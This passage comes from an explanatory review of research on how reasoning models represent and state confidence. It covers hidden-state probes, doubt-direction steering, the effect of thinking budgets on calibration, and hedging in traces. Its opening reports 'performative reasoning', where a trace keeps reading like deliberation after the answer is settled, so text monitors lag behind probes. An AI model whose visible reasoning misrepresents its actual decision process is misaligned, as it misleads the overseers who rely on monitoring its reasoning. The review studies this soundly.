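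Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final choice from a prefix of the trace. In forced answering, they cut the trace short, made the model answer immediately and read its probabilities for the four letters. They also gave the prefix to a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the option the text seemed to favor or replied that the answer was not yet clear.

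On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice well from the start of the trace, while the monitor caught up only later. The team calls this performative reasoning, meaning that the trace still reads like deliberation after the answer is settled. They measured it as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond, where all three methods improved together. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the easier and harder benchmarks was weaker.

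Part of the gap comes from the monitor's instructions not to solve the question and to prefer "can't tell" to an early guess. With those instructions, it is bound to lag on questions whose answer the model can recall at once. A monitor that had to guess might have come closer. Forced answering could also find the early answer. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's traces, it was right more often than the probe when the two disagreed. For the smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe did better, perhaps because cutting off the thinking produced an unfamiliar kind of text.

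Larger models settled on their answers earlier. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy over the trace rose from 55% for the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for DeepSeek-R1. This fits the idea that larger models recall more answers without working them out. However, probes for the mid-sized models worked at some layers and failed at others, which suggests that probe training was unstable.

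Boppana and colleagues also tested whether visible changes of course, such as backtracking, accompany uncertainty in the hidden states. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% throughout. These traces had 0.020 changes of course per step, against 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the corresponding rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The rate was therefore about half as high in the confident traces, a weaker result than the abstract's claim that such changes occur "almost exclusively" in traces where the probe shifts sharply. Changes of course tended to follow shifts in the probe in some comparisons and to precede them in others, and the pattern depended on the window the team chose.

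### A readout built from words of doubt

The probes so far learn from labelled traces. The hidden-state signal in *U-Space*, the method of Braun and colleagues, requires no correctness labels.

The method starts from two published word lists, one of 61 words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous", "undetermined" and "dubious", and one of 348 that express certainty, such as "unquestionably" and "conclusive". A separate language model sorts both lists into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

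The method then finds, for each word, the direction in which moving the hidden state would make the model more likely to write that word. It does this by working backwards from a word such as "doubtful" through the average Jacobian, a matrix that estimates how a small change in the hidden state at one layer changes the final layer, averaged over ordinary text. For each category, Braun and colleagues average the directions of the doubt words, subtract the average for the certainty words, and make the four results perpendicular to each other.

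At the marker that closes the thinking, the method projects the hidden state $h$ onto these four directions and rescales the result to a vector $\alpha$ of length 1. It then computes

$$A=\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{4}\ln^2\bigl(1+e^{2\alpha_c}\bigr)},\qquad S=A\,\bar H,$$

where $\bar H$ is the average next-token entropy over the trace and a high $S$ means that the answer is more likely to be wrong. If the state points equally towards doubt in all four categories, each $\alpha_c$ is 0.5 and $A$ is 2.63. If it points equally towards certainty, $A$ is 0.63. With the same average entropy, the first trace therefore gets about four times the uncertainty score of the second. Negative values in one category can't cancel positive ones in another. The rescaling also discards the size of the projection, so a state that barely lies along any of the four directions can score as high as one that lies strongly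 along them.

To check that the categories correspond to something in the model, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each category. The prompts in a pair differed only in whether the problem was present. In one pair, for example, a handling charge was either "never recorded" or 85 pounds. They took the difference between Qwen3.5's hidden states for the two prompts and looked up the words closest to it. For incompleteness these included "cannot" and "impossible", and for conflicting evidence "controversial" and "contentious", although the prompts contained none of this vocabulary. The closest words matched the real differences 1.5 to 2 times as strongly as they matched random directions.

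The signal also does not depend on doubt words appearing in the trace. About three-quarters of Gemma 4's traces contained none, and the score worked about as well on those traces as on the full set.

### Steering along the directions

If a direction only accompanied doubt, adding it to the hidden states should not make the model more doubtful. Braun and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.5 with

$$\tilde h_t=h_t+\lambda\,\lVert h_t\rVert\,u_c,$$

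where $u_c$ is the direction for category $c$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength as a fraction of the state's own length. They applied it at layers in the middle and later parts of the network, with strengths between about 0.03 and 0.17. In some runs they changed the states for the question only, with thinking off. In others they changed 50 tokens inside a trace, and adding the ambiguity direction made the text of that stretch lose confidence.

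This is causal evidence that the directions can affect what the model writes. But the paper gives only individual examples from one model, which don't show how often steering works. They also don't show that the directions track errors, since a model that hesitates over a simple question usually had the right answer.

Directions that do track errors may not be useful for correcting them. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) examined search problems in which a reasoning model has to explore paths, recognise dead ends and go back. A linear probe on the hidden states could detect whether the model's current path could still succeed. Shifting the hidden states along the probe's directions did not consistently improve the reasoning, even when the researchers optimised the directions to make correct final answers more likely.

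### Transfer compared with trained probes

Braun and colleagues also tested how well trained probes transfer between benchmarks. They fitted each method on 256 labelled responses from MMLU-Pro, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems), SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) or TriviaQA (factual questions), used 256 more to choose its settings, and then applied it unchanged to the other three. All the methods in this test read the state at the end of the thinking, so the test covers final answers, not intermediate ones. The table gives the average AUROC on the benchmark that supplied the labels, then the average on the others.

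| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of Zhang and colleagues | 0.818 → 0.597 | 0.794 → 0.634 | 0.774 → 0.660 |
| Linear probe | 0.810 → 0.649 | 0.792 → 0.659 | 0.754 → 0.616 |
| Difference of means | 0.773 → 0.731 | 0.722 → 0.687 | 0.700 → 0.686 |
| U-Space score, no labels | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.657 |

With labels from the same benchmark, the trained probes were clearly better than U-Space, by 0.05 to 0.12 for the probe of Zhang and colleagues. On other benchmarks, the probes lost most of their advantage over chance and usually did worse than U-Space. In one extreme case, the probe of Zhang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA for Gemma 4 had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on all three other benchmarks, as it would if it gave every answer the same score. Leaving that probe out raises Gemma 4's average on other benchmarks only from 0.597 to 0.629.

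The difference of means was much more stable. It subtracts the average hidden state of right answers from that of wrong answers, and scores a new answer by its position along the resulting direction. Because it has no weights to optimise, it is less likely to pick up features specific to one benchmark. After transfer, it matched U-Space on Gemma 4, scored lower on Qwen3.5 and scored higher on Magistral. Once the comparison controlled for trace length, U-Space scored higher on all three. Without that control, U-Space scored 0.657 on Magistral, slightly below the 0.678 from trace length alone.

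The trained methods' results come from a single sampling run, and 256 labels is few for fitting vectors with thousands of entries. More labels from several subjects might improve transfer. A trained probe is the better choice when a few hundred labelled answers are available for the kind of question the system will face. Otherwise, U-Space or a difference of means is safer than a probe trained on another domain.

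### Weights, labels and checkable answers

All of these methods need access to a model's weights, or a provider willing to run the probe inside its own service. Hidden states differ in size and meaning between models, so a probe generally needs fresh traces, labels and training for each new version. U-Space avoids the labels but needs a new average Jacobian for each model. Braun and colleagues estimated one for Magistral from 100 passages of ordinary text.

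A probe can also fail when the task changes but the model stays the same. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained directions to separate true from false statements of simple fact. They still worked on other questions of factual recall but did much worse on most tasks that required counting facts. The performance of directions for arithmetic fell quickly once an expression involved more than one operation. For at least one of the counting tasks, a newly trained probe could separate true from false, so the information was present in the hidden states but along a different direction.

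The correctness probes need questions with a known answer. Zhang and colleagues chose mathematics and logic because a program or a judge model can compare each intermediate answer with the solution. A legal argument or a research plan may have no intermediate answer to extract or solution to compare it with. An answer probe does not need a solution, but the one in *Reasoning Theater* depends on a fixed set of options. U-Space can score any finished trace, but Braun and colleagues measured its accuracy only on questions with known answers, so how well it would detect errors on other questions is unknown.

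## Whether longer thinking makes confidence more accurate

Unlike a probe, asking a model how sure it is also works with closed reasoning models, many of which let the user choose how much they think. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have reached different conclusions about whether more thinking makes the stated confidence more accurate, partly because some researchers compare a model that thinks with one that doesn't, while others raise the effort of a model that already thinks.

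### Thinking compared with not thinking

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*) compared six reasoning models with counterparts of the same size, about 32 billion parameters, that answer without long traces. In every pair except Qwen3, the two models were trained separately. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four sets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA.

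The prompt told each model to solve the question, assess its confidence and pick one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence to start the assessment.

Yoon and colleagues count a setting as a win only if ECE, Brier score and AUROC all improve. They report 33 wins in 36 settings, but their detailed results support 32. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for the version without thinking. The rows for QwQ-32B and for Qwen3 with thinking on also match to three decimals in all 24 figures, so one is probably a copy of the other. This matters because only the Qwen3 comparison uses the same weights with and without thinking.

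Two follow-up experiments report results for Qwen3 separately. In one, the models chose a confidence phrase without seeing any probabilities, and in the other they wrote only a number. The table shows the results on NonambigQA, with the value without thinking before the arrow.

| Models | ECE, phrase | AUROC, phrase | ECE, number | AUROC, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen | 0.259 → 0.219 | 0.705 → 0.736 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
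| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.222 → 0.143 | 0.672 → 0.719 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.295 → 0.302 | 0.729 → 0.768 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, thinking off → on | 0.370 → 0.246 | 0.600 → 0.710 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

AUROC rose in all eight comparisons here and in all eight on TriviaQA. ECE fell in only four of the eight here, and it mostly did not fall when the models wrote their confidence as a number. Thinking therefore made stated confidence better at ranking answers, but its effect on calibration depended on the wording of the confidence question.

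Higher accuracy can't explain the better ranking on these questions. When the models expressed confidence in phrases, the thinking models were 4 to 6 points less accurate than their counterparts in the first three pairs, and Qwen3's accuracy barely changed. However, the range of confidence the models expressed did change. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the top two phrases for more than 80% of its answers, while the distilled version used a wider range.

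In three of the exceptions to the 33 wins, all on multiple-choice questions, AUROC was higher without thinking. Yoon and colleagues explain that when a model's own result matches none of the options, it picks the nearest one and lowers its confidence from 95% to 85%, which they call an unearned advantage. But a result that matches no option is good evidence of a mistake, and a user could act on it, so these cases still count against thinking as a way to rank answers.

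### Which part of the trace matters

Yoon and colleagues tested when the improvement arises by cutting each trace at every tenth of its length and asking the model for an answer and a confidence at each cut. They used the factual questions, where accuracy changes little along the trace. For the distilled Qwen model, AUROC on NonambigQA rose by about 0.010 with each additional tenth of the trace. Models without reasoning training mostly showed no trend, and a few became less calibrated. Some of the rise may come from poor confidence estimates at the start, because reasoning models are unused to answering without a trace.

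They then edited the distilled model's finished traces and had the same model state its confidence after reading the edited version. In one edit, GPT-4.1 removed alternatives, backtracking and anything else that did not directly support the final answer.

| Trace the model read | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
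| Only the steps that support the answer | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| Passage assessing confidence removed | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

With only the supporting steps left, the ECE was about as bad as with no trace. AUROC, however, kept about half of its gain over no trace on TriviaQA and more than four-fifths on NonambigQA. The detours therefore seem mainly to lower the model's overall confidence, and much of its ability to rank answers remains without them.

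However, the edit changed more than the structure. In the published example, it cut a trace from five paragraphs to three short ones and removed every expression of doubt along with the alternatives. A model that reads only the case for an answer will probably be more confident in it, so the test can't separate the effect of exploring alternatives from that of hedging or length.

Yoon and colleagues also put three example traces from the distilled model into the prompts of models without reasoning training. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. The baseline was weak, since the model was asked for its confidence only in a second turn. With the one-turn prompt from the main comparison, GLM-4 already had an ECE of 0.246 and an AUROC of 0.643. Imitating long thinking helped, but for some models a better prompt helped as much. Qwen2.5 had a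 higher AUROC with the one-turn prompt than with the example traces, 0.720 against 0.696.

### Reasoning models and chat models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five models sold as reasoning models with six chat models, using an analysis plan registered in advance. The table shows the average results for each group.

| Question set | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | ECE, reasoning | ECE, chat |
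|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 97% | 95% | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SAT-EN (reading) | 97% | 92% | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| HaluEval (rating supplied answers) | 52% | 52% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 75% | 45% | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 54% | 53% | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The large gap on LSAT-AR goes with a 30-point difference in accuracy, so it doesn't show that the reasoning models judged themselves better. LifeEval is more informative, because accuracy was nearly equal. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. If $q_i$ is the chance that someone who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from the current age to $i$, the true probability for a guess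 $k$ and a margin of $r$ years is

$$\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i.$$

Michael and colleagues took the $q_i$ from official US life tables. The average correlation between stated and true probabilities was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Both groups adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. Averaged over all models, confidence was 34% for the one-year margin, where the true probability was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where the true probability was 92%.

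Some models may have learned the tables. An automated judge found clear use of specific table values in about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in half of those from OpenAI's o3. It found almost no such use in responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7. That model's expected calibration error (ECE) was still only 0.037 on the 692 responses with no sign of the tables.

That result is hard to attribute to thinking. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 solved only 42% and 45% of the LSAT-AR puzzles, while the other three reasoning models solved at least 95%, which suggests that the two Claude models ran without their extended thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, has an adjustable thinking budget and solved 97%. The study therefore compares stronger models with weaker ones more reliably than it compares thinking with not thinking.

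### Raising the thinking budget

Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high effort and averaged the results. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose much more. Averaged over all the benchmarks, higher effort improved calibration, although they write in the abstract that reasoning models "become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

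The claim in the abstract rests partly on questions that a model answered wrongly at every effort level, where ECE rose from low to high effort by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so their ECE equals the average stated confidence, and o3-mini therefore became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. These questions alone can't show whether it also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as it would have if its confidence had risen by, say, 10 points on answers that stayed right.

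Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a reason why confidence in wrong answers might grow as a trace gets longer. The first few tokens commit the model to a hypothesis, and each later token is more likely to support it than to contradict it. The trace becomes more coherent, and this raises the model's confidence even though the hypothesis is no more correct than before. They assume that the model never revises its first hypothesis, but reasoning models often do.

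Their experiment gives little support to the theory. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, which has no reasoning training, 47 trick questions under four prompts that requested no reasoning, light, medium or heavy reasoning. Only 42% of all responses were usable. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.49 without reasoning and by 0.25 with heavy reasoning, so overconfidence roughly halved. The reported ECE values, from 0.015 to 0.104, can't be right if they describe the same answers. For any set of answers,

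$$\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|\;\ge\;\bigl|\mathrm{conf}-\mathrm{acc}\bigr|,$$

because gaps of opposite sign can cancel only on the right-hand side. An overall gap of 0.49 therefore requires an ECE of at least 0.49.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports a clearer case of rising overconfidence. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and had it predict whether the expert writers had labeled their confidence in each as low, medium, high or very high. They varied the thinking budget from 0 to 24,576 tokens. The predicted labels were on average 6% too confident without thinking and 21.3% too confident with 384 tokens. On a second set, which rates the evidence that substances and exposures cause cancer, the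 figure rose from 15.6% without thinking to 35.6% with 320 tokens.

Accuracy on the 300 climate statements rose from 41.7% with no thinking to a peak of 45.0% with a budget between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. Compared with no thinking, the peak is ten more correct labels and the low point is 18 fewer, so chance may account for much of the curve. The increases in overconfidence that Lacombe and colleagues highlight also occur within the first few hundred tokens, which is very short for a reasoning trace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of a little thinking than about the effect of long thinking.

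*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models had to give an estimate with a 95% interval for each question. A well-calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time. Across all models and effort levels, the intervals contained it between 9% and 44% of the time.

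Pooled over nine thinking models, intervals got wider from low to medium to high effort, but coverage (the share of true values inside the intervals) did not change significantly. Individual models differed. For example, GPT-5.2's typical error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 39% at medium and 37% at high. Missing answers distort several of the other comparisons. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up its budget before answering on 89% of questions, and Gemini 3 Pro gave no valid answer on 22%. The questions they did answer tended to be easier, which made low effort look better than it was.

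Hobor and colleagues also repaired the intervals after the fact with conformal prediction. On 30% of the questions, they divided each error by the width of the model's own interval,

$$s_i=\frac{|y_i-\hat y_i|}{u_i-l_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the estimate, and $l_i$ and $u_i$ the ends of the interval. They then found the value $\hat q$ that about 95% of these scores stay below, and gave every remaining question the interval $\hat y\pm\hat q\,(u-l)$. If a model estimates 20% with an interval from 18% to 22% and $\hat q$ is 2, the new interval runs from 12% to 28%. Coverage came close to 95% in most cases. The correction needs known answers for each model, effort level and subject, and the repaired intervals may be too wide to be useful.

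### Why the studies reach different answers

Changes in accuracy explain some of the conflict, because an overconfident model's ECE falls as it gets more answers right. On GPQA, Mei and colleagues found that ECE fell by only about half as much as accuracy rose, so the models must also have become more confident. On SimpleQA, accuracy barely changed, so ECE rose by almost as much as confidence did.

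The effect of longer thinking also depends on the starting point. In the comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the models without thinking were so sure of nearly everything that any consideration of alternatives was likely to help. The lowest setting that Mei and colleagues tested already includes thinking, so their baseline includes that first gain. When Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces to make the models continue, calibration did not clearly improve. Confidence can therefore become more accurate over a trace of normal length without improving further when the trace is extended.

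The distilled Qwen model rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even after thinking, which limits its calibration on hard questions. If a model never states a confidence below 55%, its ECE on questions it answers correctly 30% of the time is at least 0.25, however well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The lack of low confidence scores barely affects ECE on TriviaQA, where the model was right 73% of the time.

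The studies also differ in what the confidence is about. Yoon and colleagues and Mei and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be right. Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini how confident climate scientists are in a statement. A model could predict the scientists' label correctly only 45% of the time and still be perfectly calibrated about itself, if it gave each prediction a 45% chance of being right. Lacombe and colleagues did not ask Gemini for that probability. Their finding that thinking inflated Gemini's labels is evidence that it overestimated the strength of scientific evidence, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model to summarise research. It is little evidence about whether thinking helps a model notice its own mistakes.

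LifeEval is closer to this task than to ordinary self-assessment, because the model has to estimate the probability of something in the world. But in LifeEval, a model can reason its way to a good estimate from what it knows about life expectancy. Climate statements don't allow such a calculation, and the expert labels depend on evidence that the model may not recall. When Lacombe and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%. They see this as evidence that limited access to information had been holding accuracy down, although the search may also have found the published reports that contain the labels.

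The most important difference between the studies is in what they measure. The evidence for thinking is strongest for ranking, since AUROC rose in all 16 of the follow-up comparisons on factual questions. None of the four studies that raised the effort reports an AUROC for stated confidence. They measure calibration error, average overconfidence or interval coverage, all of which a user can correct with labelled answers from the same model at the same effort. These experiments therefore do not show whether higher effort also makes wrong answers easier to pick out, which matters most for deciding which answers to accept.

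### Asking a model to review its own trace

A model can also use extra tokens to check a finished trace instead of lengthening it. Mei and colleagues gave each trace and its answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence in that answer, which the copy could not change. One prompt was neutral and showed the original confidence, another showed it and told the copy to look for flaws, and a third asked for flaws without showing it.

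The neutral prompt slightly raised the average ECE over GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA, and often made the copies more confident than the originals. The two prompts that asked for flaws lowered the average ECE, most of all on SimpleQA. The improvement came from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

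A request to find flaws will tend to lower confidence in every answer, right or wrong, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if the review detects no errors. One result fits this explanation. On StrategyQA, where the models did better to begin with, the prompt that withheld the original confidence increased the ECE. Comparing AUROC before and after the review would show whether the reviewer lowers its confidence more on wrong answers, but the paper measures only calibration error.

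Yoon and colleagues found similar results on a smaller scale by editing reasoning traces. Removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence lowered AUROC by 0.019 on TriviaQA and 0.031 on NonambigQA, so the assessment helped rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Removing it had little effect on calibration, with ECE slightly better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

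HaluEval, one of the question sets that Michael and colleagues used, tests a simpler kind of review. The prompt presents a ready-made answer as the model's own earlier one and asks how likely it is to be correct. About half of the answers are deliberately false, and most come with a short passage containing the relevant facts. o3's average confidence in these answers was 54%, with an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4's was 96%, with an ECE of 0.45, the worst of all eleven models. The study classes both as reasoning models, so that label alone doesn't predict whether a model will doubt an answer presented as its own.

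## Hedging words in the trace

A reasoning model may write "wait", "maybe" or "I'm not sure" dozens of times in one trace without being prompted to express doubt.

Such hedging could match the model's internal confidence, so that the model writes "probably" when its computations favor a result only moderately. It could also predict errors, so that traces with more hedges are more often wrong. Hedging can have either property without the other. If a model has high internal confidence in a wrong formula and states it without hedging, its wording matches its confidence but gives no warning of the error. If a model has learned to write "maybe" whenever a question looks hard, its hedges would mark the questions where errors are common, even though its internal confidence in every step may be high.

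### Doubt and accuracy in 15,282 traces

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) studied the link between hedging and errors, using 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Eight of the models had reasoning training. The responses covered six benchmarks, three text-only and three with images. GPT-4o read each question, the correct answer and the model's full output, and marked nine behaviours as present or absent. A trace counted as expressing uncertainty if it explicitly acknowledged doubt or ambiguity anywhere. On 600 MATH-500 traces, GPT-4o's labels for this behaviour agreed with those of three other judge models, with a kappa of 0.71 to 0.79 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

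For each behaviour $b$ they computed its lift,

$$\mathrm{Lift}(b)=P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ present})-P(\text{correct}\mid b\text{ absent}).$$

Among text-only responses, 51.4% of those that expressed uncertainty were correct, compared with 65.3% of the others, a lift of −13.9 percentage points. The table compares the three behaviours that thinking models show much more often than other models. Its last two columns come from a separate test on repeated samples of the same questions.

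| Behaviour | Typical wording | Share of MATH-500 traces, thinking / other models | Lift, text-only (points) | Same question, Qwen3-4B thinking (points) | Same question, Qwen3-4B instruct (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | "maybe", "I'm not sure" | 43.5% / 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Self-correction | "wait", "actually" | 54.6% / 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Testing hypotheses | "alternatively", "suppose" | 42.8% / 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |

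Across the six benchmarks, 25% to 85% of the thinking models' traces expressed uncertainty, compared with 4% to 28% for the other models. Expressed uncertainty was still a weak sign of error in the thinking models. In their text-only traces, it appeared in 49.7% of the wrong ones and 34.9% of the correct ones. Using its absence as a yes-or-no score for correctness therefore gives an AUROC of only about 0.57.

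"Wait" usually marks a correction, which is associated with right answers, while "maybe" is associated with wrong ones, so a word list that counts both combines signals that partly cancel. Self-correction matters most after a mistake. Among traces in which GPT-4o found at least one reasoning failure, those with a self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without.

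Pooling different kinds of models makes the effect look smaller. Among the vision-language models, the lift of expressed uncertainty was −30.2 points for thinking models and −24.8 for the others, but only −16.1 for all of them together. Thinking models hedge more and are also more accurate, so most of the hedged traces come from the better models. Lift should therefore be calculated separately for each model, as a user would apply it.

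Hedging seems to become rarer and more informative as models grow. On MathVista, the share of Qwen3-VL thinking traces that expressed uncertainty fell from 66.7% at 2 billion parameters to 43.7% at 32 billion. Over the same range, the lift, computed on thinking and instruct responses together, went from −4.5 to −18.5 points. In a supplementary test of seven frontier models on GPQA Diamond, the lift was −23.2 points, but the test used only the text visible to users, which omits the raw trace for many closed models.

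A single label for the whole trace also doesn't show whether a doubt was resolved before the answer. In a sample of thinking traces, the first expression of uncertainty came on average 35% of the way through. If a model raises the possibility that it misread the question, then rereads it and rules that out, its trace gets the same label as one that still expresses uncertainty at the answer.

### Hard questions or bad traces

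The negative lift could arise because models hedge more on hard questions, where they also make more mistakes. To test this, Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. They compared the accuracy of traces that did and did not express uncertainty on the same problem. For the thinking version, accuracy was about the same (a difference of +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +3.4). For the instruct version, traces that expressed uncertainty were 9.4 points less accurate (interval −16.8 to −2.8).

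In the thinking model, then, doubt is informative about the question but not about which attempt at it failed. It could help decide which questions a person should check, but not which of several traces to choose. The test was fairly insensitive because about 88% of the thinking model's traces were correct, and on any problem where all eight were right, the difference is zero whatever the wording. Self-correction still showed a gap of 26.7 points under the same conditions, so a strong effect of doubt would probably have appeared.

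The paper's strongest predictor, "confidence calibration", is harder to accept. GPT-4o gave this mark to traces whose expressed certainty matched the strength of their reasoning. Of the text-only traces with the mark, 99.6% were correct, against 20.0% of the rest. By the definition, a wrong trace that expresses justified doubt is well calibrated. Many wrong traces did express doubt, but only 0.6% of wrong traces received the mark. GPT-4o could see the correct answer, so the mark probably largely reflects whether the trace's answer was right.

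Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the mark was also rare on lucky guesses, meaning right answers reached by bad reasoning. This shows that the mark doesn't simply reflect whether the answer is correct. However, the same judge, using the same information, decided which answers were lucky. A user who doesn't know the answer would need a judge that doesn't know it either, and the study did not test one.

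### Hedge counts and trace length

A longer trace has more room for hedging, and wrong traces tend to be longer. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in each trace and ranked traces with fewer of them as more likely to be correct. For Qwen3-8B with thinking on, this score had an AUROC of 0.807 on MATH-500, while trace length alone reached 0.868.

To test whether the hedge count adds anything beyond length, Althoubi removed the effect of length much as Mallappa did for DeepConf, but using ranks. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance. Dividing the hedge count by the length gave 0.611, against 0.815 for the raw count in that comparison. Althoubi takes both results as evidence that hedge counts are a proxy for length. The second result leaves a little room for doubt because 0.611 is above chance, but length may explain this too, since hedges per token can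 still vary with it.

The fitted model that combined six signals gave a similar result. With trace length and the four other signals included, hedging had a weight between −0.03 and 0.04 in seven of eight model configurations, and 0.16 in Qwen3-32B with thinking. Agreement among samples had a weight of at least 0.83 in all eight. Devic and colleagues, as summarised by Althoubi, found that counting a few common tokens at which traces tend to branch works about as well as trace length. These counts may also track length, since the same study found a rank correlation above 0.8 between length and the number of high-entropy tokens.

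The correction for length can go wrong. For Gemma-3-12B, which has no reasoning training, it lowered the AUROC of the hedge count from 0.467 to 0.148. Ties are a more likely cause than hedging being a strong sign of a correct answer once length is accounted for. If most of the model's answers contain no hedging words, their counts are all zero, and subtracting a length trend ranks them by length in reverse. Length had an AUROC of 0.893 for this model, so the reverse ranking would score about 0.107, not far from 0.148. Ties should matter much less for a thinking model that hedges in most traces, but a length-corrected score near zero is a reason to check the counts before interpreting it.

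Nyandwi and colleagues also grouped traces by how complex GPT-4o judged their reasoning to be, and the lift of expressed uncertainty was negative in every group. For vision-language models, it ranged from −11.9 to −22.6 points. Each group mixed models and benchmarks, so it still contained easy and hard questions, which makes this finding consistent with Althoubi's.

### Measuring whether the words fit the confidence

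Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined whether hedging matches internal confidence, whatever the answer turns out to be. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and gave every step $s_i$ two numbers between 0 and 1. The decisiveness $D(s_i)$ describes how certain the wording sounds, and $C(s_i)$ estimates the model's internal confidence. The faithfulness of the step is

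$$F(s_i)=1-|D(s_i)-C(s_i)|.$$

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored decisiveness using example phrases paired with numbers, such as about 0.69 for "probably" and 1.0 for "The answer is 100." Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 on short factual statements and 0.63 on longer texts. None of the rated texts were reasoning traces. A bare calculation contains no hedge, so a trace full of equations will generally score as decisive.

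Internal confidence has no single agreed measure, so they used three:

- The **recurrent confidence chain** starts from the probabilities of the tokens in a step. It keeps those tokens whose hidden states are closely related to the previous step and averages their probabilities into a local confidence $q_i$. It then carries earlier doubt forward with $p_i=0.4\,q_i+0.6\,p_{i-1}$. If four steps have local confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the running values are 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.78, so the weak third step still lowers the fourth.
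- **DeepConf's token confidence**, here computed from the five most probable tokens, is averaged over the step. It is not a probability, so Gani and colleagues divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 from the range they saw in early experiments.
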